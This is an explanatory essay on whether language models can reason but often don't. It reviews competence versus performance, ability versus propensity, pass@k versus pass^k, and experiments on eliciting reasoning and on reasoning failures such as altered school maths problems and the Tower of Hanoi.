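# Whether language models reason reliably: the gap between the ability to reason and the tendency to use it

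## What it means to be able to reason and not do it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. The strongest models of 2026 solve problems in research mathematics, but they also fail questions that a child gets right, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash to wash the car. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, noted the same mismatch in earlier systems that easily handled college-level mathematics but could fail on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1.

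A simple explanation is that the models can reason but often don't. That may be right, but it depends on what "can" means. A model that answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, or only after a hint, can answer it in some sense, though probably not in a sense that would satisfy anyone who has to rely on the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. Software around the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of draws. At ordinary settings the draw involves chance, so a model asked the same question twice can get it right one time and wrong the other.

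A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes what comes next, so it can use partial results later. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions or to reason. A reasoning model (some authors say "thinking model") has had further training to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Many reasoning models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much chain of thought they write. Sometimes the user or the company that runs the model chooses the setting, and sometimes the model itself varies the amount from question to question. Someone who sees only a wrong answer often can't tell how much reasoning went into it.

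The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function that computes the scores. They count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method of drawing tokens, and the hidden instructions and content filters that companies add. They admit that this is largely a convention. Under it, reasoning effort would also be a background condition, because changing it doesn't change the function. But a base model and the reasoning model trained from it are two different models, because the further training does change the function.

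### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, a system's knowledge or internal capacity, from performance, what the system does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms into linguistics in 1965. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" fails in performance but knows how to conjugate the verb. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin also fails in performance, but because they lack competence in the language. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have adopted these terms. For example, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for possessing a capability and "performance" for manifesting it successfully.

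Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines mostly neglect the distinction between competence and performance, and that they could learn from psychologists who study infants and animals. Those psychologists look for an obstacle that might be hiding a competence, remove it, and test again. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers showed them puppet shows instead, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which showed that they did have the competence. The same method can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language, and he picked up some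 words and short phrases but never the grammar. This strengthened the case that he lacked the competence, since his vocal tract couldn't explain the failure to learn sign language.

Firestone's machine examples are image classifiers, and they also include both kinds of failure. Some classifiers gave patterns of visual noise seemingly absurd labels such as "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list, and people given the same constraint agreed with them more often than chance would predict. Nine other networks could learn whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the obvious obstacles explained this failure. These systems are too old and too different to tell us much about current language models, but the same procedure can be applied to those models.

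*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses when a language model's failures show that it lacks an ability. It describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, which leads the tutor to suspect cheating or memorised answers. Critics similarly infer that language models lack an ability when they fail on slightly altered questions. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this inference only when no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the ability intact. For example, models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. The mistake may therefore come from how the model receives the word rather than from an inability to count. Grzankowski and colleagues also cite a list of obstacles from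 the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf: incidental task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

If any failure can be blamed on some obstacle, no failure can count against the claim that the ability exists. The psychologists avoided this problem by naming the obstacle in advance and checking whether performance recovered without it. Claims that a language model has a hidden ability should be tested the same way.

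### Ability and tendency

An obstacle such as bad eyesight can make a capable system fail. A model can also fail without any obstacle, by giving a quick answer when a few lines of working would have produced the right one. For such cases, researchers distinguish ability, or capability, from tendency, or propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes this as the difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do. What a model does on a particular occasion depends on both, and on any obstacles.

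Ability and propensity also differ mathematically, according to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In a standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply success gives way to failure, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A higher θ never reduces the chance of success. A propensity, though, can be too strong or too weak, so they multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit. Success is then likely only in a band between the limits. For example, suppose a system that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot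 holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. In their experiments, measures of ability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

They measured four propensities: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They didn't measure a tendency to reason, but the tendency to write out a chain of thought plausibly works the same way, since too little produces hasty mistakes and too much wastes time and money on questions that don't need it.

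Their test sets consist of deliberately easy questions, so that wrong answers would reflect a model's propensity to reason rather than its ability. Much of the interest in questions that a child can answer has the same basis. If a model solves hard problems but misses an easy one, lack of ability seems an unlikely cause. But a question that is easy for a child may not be easy for a model. Counting letters, for example, is considerably harder for a system that receives tokens than for a child who sees letters.

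### When "can" is too easy to satisfy

Harding and Sharadin begin with the definition they think most practitioners use. A model is able to do a thing if, under some set of background conditions, it does the thing reliably across a range of suitable questions. The word "reliably" excludes luck. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing anything a language model writes, but nobody would credit it with a language model's abilities. The definition requires reliability only under some set of conditions because a model can have an ability and still fail when the prompt is bad.

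That second phrase allows too much, however. Suppose we instruct a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask it for 23 + 34. It outputs the correct answer without doing any addition. Similarly, if the prompt contained the answer to each question, any model that can copy text would be reliable at everything. Harding and Sharadin call such conditions gerrymandered. Memorisation causes the same problem but is harder to notice. In their running example, Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but he may have seen all of these vases before with their labels on, or the forgeries may just happen to be shabbier. They also give the real case of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance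 dropped when researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer.

Their remedy is a conditional definition. A model is able to do X if, under some set of conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when that output is best explained by its being directed at X. They describe such a model as "trying" to do X, without meaning much more by the word. They also offer a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same otherwise. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should alter its answer, but replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of" should not. The prompt that requires the answer 57 fails the first check. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if the model happens to answer 57. An evaluator discards the answers that fail, counts the successes among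 the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. If only a handful of answers remain, the evaluator should be wary of drawing conclusions.

On this account, a model can be able to do something and still seldom do it, because it may succeed when it tries but rarely try. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human ratings, a common kind of safety training, makes a model much less likely to attempt hate speech but leaves it about as capable of producing it as before. If it matters how often a model will do something in practice, they recommend measuring and reporting its propensity to try.

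Reasoning fits the scheme less neatly. Harding and Sharadin hold that prompting for a chain of thought affects how likely a model is to succeed if it tries, not whether it tries. On their view, a model that immediately gives a wrong answer to a puzzle has tried and failed, but if the task is to work the puzzle out step by step, the same model never tried. Two people who agree on every observation could therefore disagree about whether the model "can reason but didn't" because they describe the task differently.

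The conditional account also has a known gap. If training stopped a model from ever attempting hate speech, under any prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair from the philosophy of human action. It requires that some route to the result be practically available to the model, meaning the model has a real probability of taking it. Under the repaired account, a model lacks the ability to do something if no condition would ever lead it to do it.

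Other writers use thresholds to avoid defining capability too generously. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance exceeds a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a minimum chance of success on a task, to rule out lucky guesses. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed question is not enough for a diagnosis, because unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers could each have caused the failure.

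It makes sense, then, to say that a model has an ability if it succeeds dependably on varied versions of a task under at least one reasonable condition. A condition that reveals the answer is not reasonable. How dependable the model must be is a choice that depends on the stakes.

### Two models that both score 95 percent

An average score can't separate an ability that a model uses unreliably from one that is partly missing. To tell them apart, evaluators put every question to the model several times and compute two measures, each averaged over the questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, which are models that look things up and change records on a customer's behalf. In programming, they note, pass@k is a fair measure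 because automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt among many. A customer gets only one attempt and needs it to work. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe pass@k as measuring whether retries can rescue the task, and pass^k as measuring whether success is consistently reproducible.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k, the formula that *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives for pass^k. Because p is unknown in practice, evaluators run a question many times and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. With 10 runs and 8 successes, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is about 33%. Raising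 the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fourth power would give 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

Suppose Model A has a 5% chance of error on each attempt, whatever the question, while Model B always fails the same 5% of questions and gets the rest right.

| | Average score | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | about 100% | 81.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% |

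Model A's chance of getting a question wrong four times in a row is 0.05^4, about six in a million, so its pass@4 is practically 100%. Its chance of answering correctly all four times is 0.95^4, or 81.5%, so nearly one question in five will show at least one error in four attempts. For model B, the number of attempts makes no difference. Model A can answer every question but does so unreliably, while model B is perfectly dependable on most of the test and shows no ability on the rest.

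A test with one attempt per question can't distinguish model A from model B because it measures only the total variation in results, which is the same for both. Milletarì and Kundu split that variation into a part between tasks, which comes from some tasks being harder for the model than others, and a part within each task, which comes from chance. For model A, the between-task part is zero and the within-task part is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. For model B, the between-task part is 0.0475 and the within-task part is zero.

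Real models fall somewhere between A and B. In τ-bench, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that later ones have long surpassed, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been roughly 2% (0.61^8) if it had resembled A, with the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had resembled B. Some of its failures were therefore stable, and many were due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that when pass^k is low but pass@k is high, success depends heavily on which path the model happens to explore.

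When k is very large, pass@k is too lenient a test of ability. A question that a model gets right once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1000 of 63%, and even UNIFORM will eventually produce a correct answer. Defining ability as success under "some conditions" has the same problem, with many prompts instead of many attempts.

### The gap across conditions

Model B's failures under one prompt and one effort setting don't show that it lacks the ability to reason. B might answer the questions it failed correctly if the prompt asked it to work step by step, or if someone raised the effort from low to high. In that case, B had the ability all along, but the first condition never brought it out. If B's chance of success under that condition is zero, repeating the questions there would never reveal the ability.

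The gap between ability and tendency therefore has two forms. In the first, a model under fixed conditions gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, which shows up as a pass@k well above pass^k. In the second, a model consistently fails under one prompt or effort setting and consistently succeeds under another, so finding the gap requires changing the condition. Elicitation is the deliberate search for a condition that works, and researchers may vary the prompt, the sampling, the effort or even the training. Harding and Sharadin treat training as producing a new model, but they accept that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

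A model that succeeds under one fair condition, across varied questions, has the ability being tested, but a model that fails under every condition tried may still have it, because nobody may have found the right condition yet. People can also disagree about which conditions are fair. A prompt that tells the model to look for a hidden assumption may get it to use an ability it already had, or may supply the hardest step of the reasoning.

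The right conditions for a test also depend on its purpose. To compare what two models can do, Harding and Sharadin would give each one the conditions that suit it best, as long as it is actually attempting the task. But a customer who will only use the default settings needs to know how the model performs under them.

There are three main views of why language models fail easy questions: they can reason but often don't, their ability to reason is missing or narrower than it looks, or they choose badly when to reason. Their proponents disagree about how consistently current models answer easy questions correctly, what a correct answer shows about how the model reached it, whether training adds reasoning ability or teaches a model when to use it, and why a model sometimes works out the right answer and then does something else.

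## The view that models can reason but often do not

People who hold this view give more weight to a model's successes than to its failures. If a model solves a new problem that takes several steps, and neither luck nor memory can explain the right answer, it must be able to carry out steps of that kind. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it can't, because the wording of the prompt, the format of the answer or a habit of answering at once could have caused the error. Tsui (2025) concludes in *Self-Correction Bench* that models are mostly able to correct the mistakes they leave uncorrected. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, similarly conclude that capable models have reasoning abilities that they don't use on their own.

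The view that models can reason but often do not goes further than saying that models reason, because it attributes their failures to not using an ability they have. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that a model reasons when it writes out its steps and builds on them, but they blame its brittleness on a lack of common sense and of contact with the world.

Researchers can test the view as psychologists test infants, by removing a suspected obstacle without giving any help with the problem itself.

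### Obstacles that can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that when researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models, they suspect that a good score may hide a lack of competence but seldom ask whether a bad score hides competence. Millière and Rathkopf call this "auxiliary oversight", and their account of the three obstacles is meant to correct it.

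Auxiliary task demands are things that a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. To test a model's grammar, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, 1 or 2. The model then has to handle the question as well as the grammar. Researchers can avoid the question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods and often got better results from the probabilities. Unequal test conditions can also make models look less capable. In one comparison, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

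Limits on computation matter because a model can do only so much work before it produces its first token. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 illustrates this because it can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before it answers. Its developers tested it on a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the "blank" were too big. Given the same prompt, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

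Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 is 2. The network developed a general method for these sums but kept getting new ones wrong because answers it had memorised during training interfered with the method. Its performance on new sums recovered after further training removed the memorised answers. We can infer little from a small network with one task about how often large language models fail for the same reason.

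Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's ability because its method differs from ours. For example, a model that adds numbers by a strange but general procedure still has the ability to add.

None of this shows that any particular failure hides an ability, and for that we need experiments.

### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", to every arithmetic problem. The accuracy of a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the MultiArith problem set, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school word problems.

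Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, elicited reasoning without changing the prompt. A model's answer usually starts with the most likely first token or one close to it. They instead tried each of the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue normally. Some of the less likely tokens led to a chain of thought. The model's confidence in its final answer also tended to be higher when it produced one, so they could use that confidence to choose between the continuations. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a large base model, Google's PaLM 2, from 34.8% to 63.2%.

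Many newer models write out their steps without being asked, so neither method would make as much difference today. The results are still good evidence that the older models could do considerably more than their default answers showed. Venhoff and colleagues have since made a similar case for base models by adjusting the models' internal activity.

### Mistakes that models correct only in someone else's text

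To separate not knowing that something is wrong from not acting on that knowledge, Tsui compared two versions of the same question and mistake. In one, the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model responds. In the other, the user only asks for 1 + 1, and the experimenter starts the model's response with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The versions differ only in the markers that show who is speaking.

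Tsui then calculates a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's text)

This measure is 0 if the model does equally well in both cases, and 1 if the model never recovers from a mistake in its own text. The average across 14 open models running without a long chain of thought was 0.645. The table gives the models' average accuracy on Tsui's three sets of questions.

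| | 286 trivial questions | 1,313 school maths problems with a planted mistake | 448 harder maths problems with a real model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the user's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Mistake in the model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, with "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, with "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |

Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The trivial questions are the weakest part of this evidence because about half of them have only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is smaller. A model that switched its answer after "Wait" would always get these right. Switching isn't enough on the maths problems, where the model has to find the correct number.

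When the mistake is in the user's text, the model begins a fresh response, but when it is in the model's own text, the model is continuing after what looks like a finished answer and can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the position in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to stop after a complete answer, which would still be a failure to use an ability but would have little to do with whose mistake it was.

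The size of the effect also depends on the mistakes having been planted. Tsui separately collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui reasonably regards this as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model knew enough to catch. Still, attributing the mistakes to the user fixed only a small minority of them, so the figure of 64.5% shouldn't be read as the share of everyday mistakes that a model could have fixed.

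Newer models show less of the effect, at least when they write a long chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%, while the reasoning models Tsui tested had a small one or none. Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run with or without a long chain of thought, provides the cleanest comparison. Its average accuracy after a mistake in its own text was 4.5% without a long chain of thought, 79.3% with "Wait" added, and 89.4% with a long chain of thought. Tsui didn't test the strongest models of 2026, and most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's response, which the experiment requires.

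### Methods that models have but do not use

Li and colleagues looked at reasoning more broadly, not just at the blind spot for mistakes. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step, working backwards from a goal and judging one's own knowledge. A language model then marked where each element occurred in about 192,000 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models. The researchers also recorded people thinking aloud on 30 problems, which gave them 1,346 transcripts for comparison.

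In the revised version of this study, both people and models narrowed their methods on ill-structured problems, which have no clear goal or no single right answer. Human transcripts contained 41% fewer elements on these problems than on well-structured ones, and model transcripts contained 26% fewer, so the narrowing isn't specific to models. The contrast was sharper in the first version, which had only 54 human transcripts and was covered by The Decoder, a technology news site. In that version, models fell back on a few simple methods when a problem was ill-structured, while people stayed flexible.

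The remaining difference is in how people and models supervise their own reasoning. When problems were ill-structured, people focused slightly more on their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models focused on these less. Models also checked their work much less when there was no answer they could recompute. Li and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on problems with checkable answers.

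They also found that models most often started building a solution straight away, which fits the view well. In 45% of transcripts on diagnosis problems, for example, the model began by reasoning forward from the given facts. The approach most associated with success was to begin by picking out the relevant features and constraints.

To test whether models could do better, the researchers turned the successful sequences into instructions and put them before each problem. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting values, list ways to resolve the conflict, and work out the consequences of each. The researchers tried this on 15 open models, which they split into three groups by usual accuracy. The strongest five improved from 59.0% to 64.3% overall, with gains of 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas. The middle group barely changed,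 and the weakest group lost 3.6 points on average. One model in the weakest group, Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, gained 21 points on ill-structured problems and lost 23 on well-structured ones.

The gain on dilemmas may be partly an artefact of the grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the responses that the grader used for comparison on problems without a verifiable answer. A response could therefore have scored better because it resembled Claude's approach, without being better reasoned. This concern applies less to the strongest group's 5.9-point gain on well-structured problems.

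All 15 models are open, and the strongest group is three Qwen3 models, OpenThinker-32B and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These are well behind the leading models of 2026, and it is not known whether the leading models would gain anything from such instructions.

### People also reason less than they can

The distinction between being able to reason and being inclined to is much older than language models. Cronbach (1949), in *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, separated tests of maximum performance, in which people try their best, from tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. Stanovich (2009), in *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, applies this distinction to thinking. He argues that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason when told to, and that their tendency to reason unprompted is a separate trait that needs its own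 measures. People with equal intelligence scores can differ considerably in this tendency.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many university students answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although they could easily check that this makes the total $1.20. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People readily answer "two", even though they know the Ark was Noah's, and early or smaller language models often did the same. These mistakes don't show that people can't subtract or don't know the story.

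Excusing such mistakes in people while counting them against models would be a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes this point about grammar, where critics may demand near-perfect scores from a model while ignoring human mistakes. It also allows that human errors should count too if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume.

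Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, favour that second correction. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the likelier of two ways to fill a gap. People got only 71% right. They knew that if the soup was on the stove and Ali turned the stove on, the soup would get warmer. But if the soup was on the table when Ali turned on the stove, they often failed to choose "colder", and so did the models. When the scenario instead stated that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, people were highly accurate, so they had the relevant knowledge but often did not use it when the question took the first form.

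Although these results seem to support the view, Studdiford and Lupyan think that people and models both match the whole situation to familiar patterns, so a change of detail can change the answer. Carelessness is an unlikely cause of people's mistakes, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat them when they saw the same item again, and would even justify them. Inside the models, the researchers found representations of both a scenario's abstract structure and its particular content, but the parts that responded to content were mainly responsible for making the models' answers resemble people's. On this account, people and models may have no general reasoning ability that they are failing to use.

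The human comparison therefore shows that a reasoner can fail easy questions, so a model's failure on them doesn't prove that it can't reason. Whether a particular model has an ability to reason that it isn't using can't be settled this way. The strongest models in this study did better than people, with DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, though their pattern of errors was also less human.

### Does the prompt release the reasoning or supply it?

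The best objection to the experiments is that the added text may supply some of the reasoning. If a prompt reminds a model that the car has to be at the car wash, a correct answer shows very little about the model's ability to reason. The instructions for dilemmas are less blatant, but they still give the model a method that someone else worked out. Success then shows that the model can follow the method, but perhaps not that it could have found it.

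Li and colleagues can reply that their instructions helped the stronger models but, on average, not the weaker ones, which should have gained at least as much if the instructions contained the solution. This reply has some merit, but the weaker models may be bad at following a long set of instructions. The Decoder also considered it unclear whether the guidance helped models use abilities they already had or only helped them retrieve patterns learned in training.

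One of several ways to control for the objection is to use a prompt with no content that bears on the problem. "Let's think step by step" comes close, and Wang and Zhou's method and Huginn's extra repetitions add no words at all. These results are the hardest to reconcile with the objection, because the model produced all the steps towards the answer.

Another control is a matched prompt that should not help. Kojima and colleagues tried several on MultiArith. Adding "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly below the 17.7% the model scored with no addition, so extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. For the instructions of Li and colleagues, a suitable match would be equally long and detailed instructions for a different type of problem. For "Wait", it would be a neutral word that also keeps the response going. Researchers could also add "Wait" after correct answers. If models then abandoned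 many of them, the word would be prompting a change of answer as much as a check.

Tsui ran a control of this kind that doesn't involve words. Tsui measured how a model's internal activity differs between when a mistake is in its own text and when it is in the user's, then shifted the activity towards the user's case. With Llama-3.1-8B on the school maths problems, this raised accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and a shift in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The 25.8% was still well below the 65.2% the model reached when the mistake was in the user's text.

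Tsui gave the same Llama model a small amount of further training on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. On the school maths problems, accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while accuracy after a mistake in the user's text fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The training evidently didn't make the model better at maths in general, so the improvement must have come largely from using what it had already learned. That could include some of the answers, however, because the school problems come from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021 and may have been in the model's training data. The last control is therefore to test on newly written problems, which would show whether "Wait" and the extra training bring out reasoning or only improve recall of memorised answers.

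Even a prompt that passes all these tests gives the model some help. "Let's think step by step" tells it to work through the problem, and "Wait" suggests that it should reconsider something. Neither contains the solution, so the models that recovered were able to do the work once they had started. But a person who has to be told each time to check their sums isn't fully competent at bookkeeping, and the same is true of a model if the ability to reason includes knowing when to start.

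## The view that the failures show a missing ability

On this view, a model that solves one version of a problem but fails another never had the general method that its success suggested. Someone who knows how to work out a phone bill can do it for any caller, price per minute or length of call, because the method doesn't depend on those details. If a model's success does depend on them, it must have learned something narrower than the method. It may only be able to handle problems that resemble its training data, which would explain both its successes and its failures.

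Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a goal that is new to the reasoner. Without novelty, they argue, nobody can tell reasoning from remembering a solution or copying steps seen before. Applying known steps to larger problems also counts as reasoning under this definition. They think language models match a question to similar ones from training instead of reasoning, though they accept that models can match fairly abstract steps and not just words. They cite Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models did better on material that appeared more often in their training data. They also cite work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others suggesting that the models' reasoning is fragile and not formal.

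The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a similar case for much longer. In 2012 he wrote in the New Yorker that deep learning, the technique behind language models, had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he argues that reasoning is still a core problem and that companies should look for alternatives to language models. He names Kambhampati as a fellow sceptic.

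This view is consistent with impressive results, since a system that has learned enough patterns could solve many hard problems. But it also predicts, as researchers can test, that changing a problem in ways that don't affect how to solve it will still affect the system's answers.

### The range of failures

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) review failures in many kinds of reasoning. They call a failure fundamental if it comes from a model's design or training and affects many tasks, and application-specific if it is limited to one domain, such as judging what other people believe. They also describe robustness failures, which matter most to the argument about rules. In these, a model does well on a question but badly on a slightly different version of it.

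When a text updates a piece of information several times, the earlier versions interfere with a model's recall of the latest one much more than they would with a person's. Models can answer differently when someone rephrases a question without changing its logic, or presents the same facts in another order. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1-mini pass many standard tests of whether they can follow a character's false belief, but small changes to the story still cause mistakes. A model's moral judgements can also change when the same question is asked in another language.

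Marcus describes the review as finding problems everywhere its authors looked. (He discloses that Goodman once worked with him at a company Marcus founded.) Song and colleagues claim less. They aren't trying to settle whether models reason as people do. A collection of failures also can't show how common failures are, and some of the work they discuss concerns models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

People also make several of these mistakes, such as being swayed by how a question is framed or giving too much weight to the first number mentioned. Song and colleagues think that models inherit such biases partly from human-written text and from the people who rate their answers. As with the bat-and-ball problem, these mistakes don't show that a reasoner lacks the rule. A failure supports the view that an ability is missing only if a person who knew the rule would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

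### School problems with altered details

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for such failures in the GSM8K school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They made other versions harder by adding relevant clauses, such as a discount on any phone bill above $10. To others, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

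The table shows the accuracy of a small open model from Google, a standard OpenAI model and an early OpenAI reasoning model.

| | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem is the purest test of the argument about rules, and it made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores. The drops in other models are also open to doubt. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that both scores come from samples, so the comparison should allow for chance in both. With only 100 problems, a score of 95% has a standard error of about two points. Mirzadeh and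 colleagues concede that the drops aren't statistically significant if this objection is accepted.

The drops in accuracy from the irrelevant clause are much too large for that explanation. They could still reflect a habit of using every number given, since school problems seldom contain one that the solver should ignore, but a few examples should have corrected such a habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. The examples made no difference to Llama 3 8B and slightly reduced the accuracy of a Phi-3 model. A missing ability is therefore a plausible explanation for small models of that period. It is less convincing for o1-preview, which coped with the longer problems and lost the least accuracy from the irrelevant clause.

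### Puzzles that get longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. Iman Mirzadeh and Mehrdad Farajtabar of Apple also worked on the study of school problems. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The solver moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

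Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time when it wrote a long chain of thought. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and on every puzzle their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though they were usually far below their output limit.

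Shojaee and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit on what more reasoning can achieve. But a model that stops with most of its budget unused could also be failing to use an ability it has. They found better evidence for a missing ability when they put the solution method in the prompt. The model then only had to carry out the method, but it did barely any better on the Tower of Hanoi or on another puzzle, Checker Jumping.

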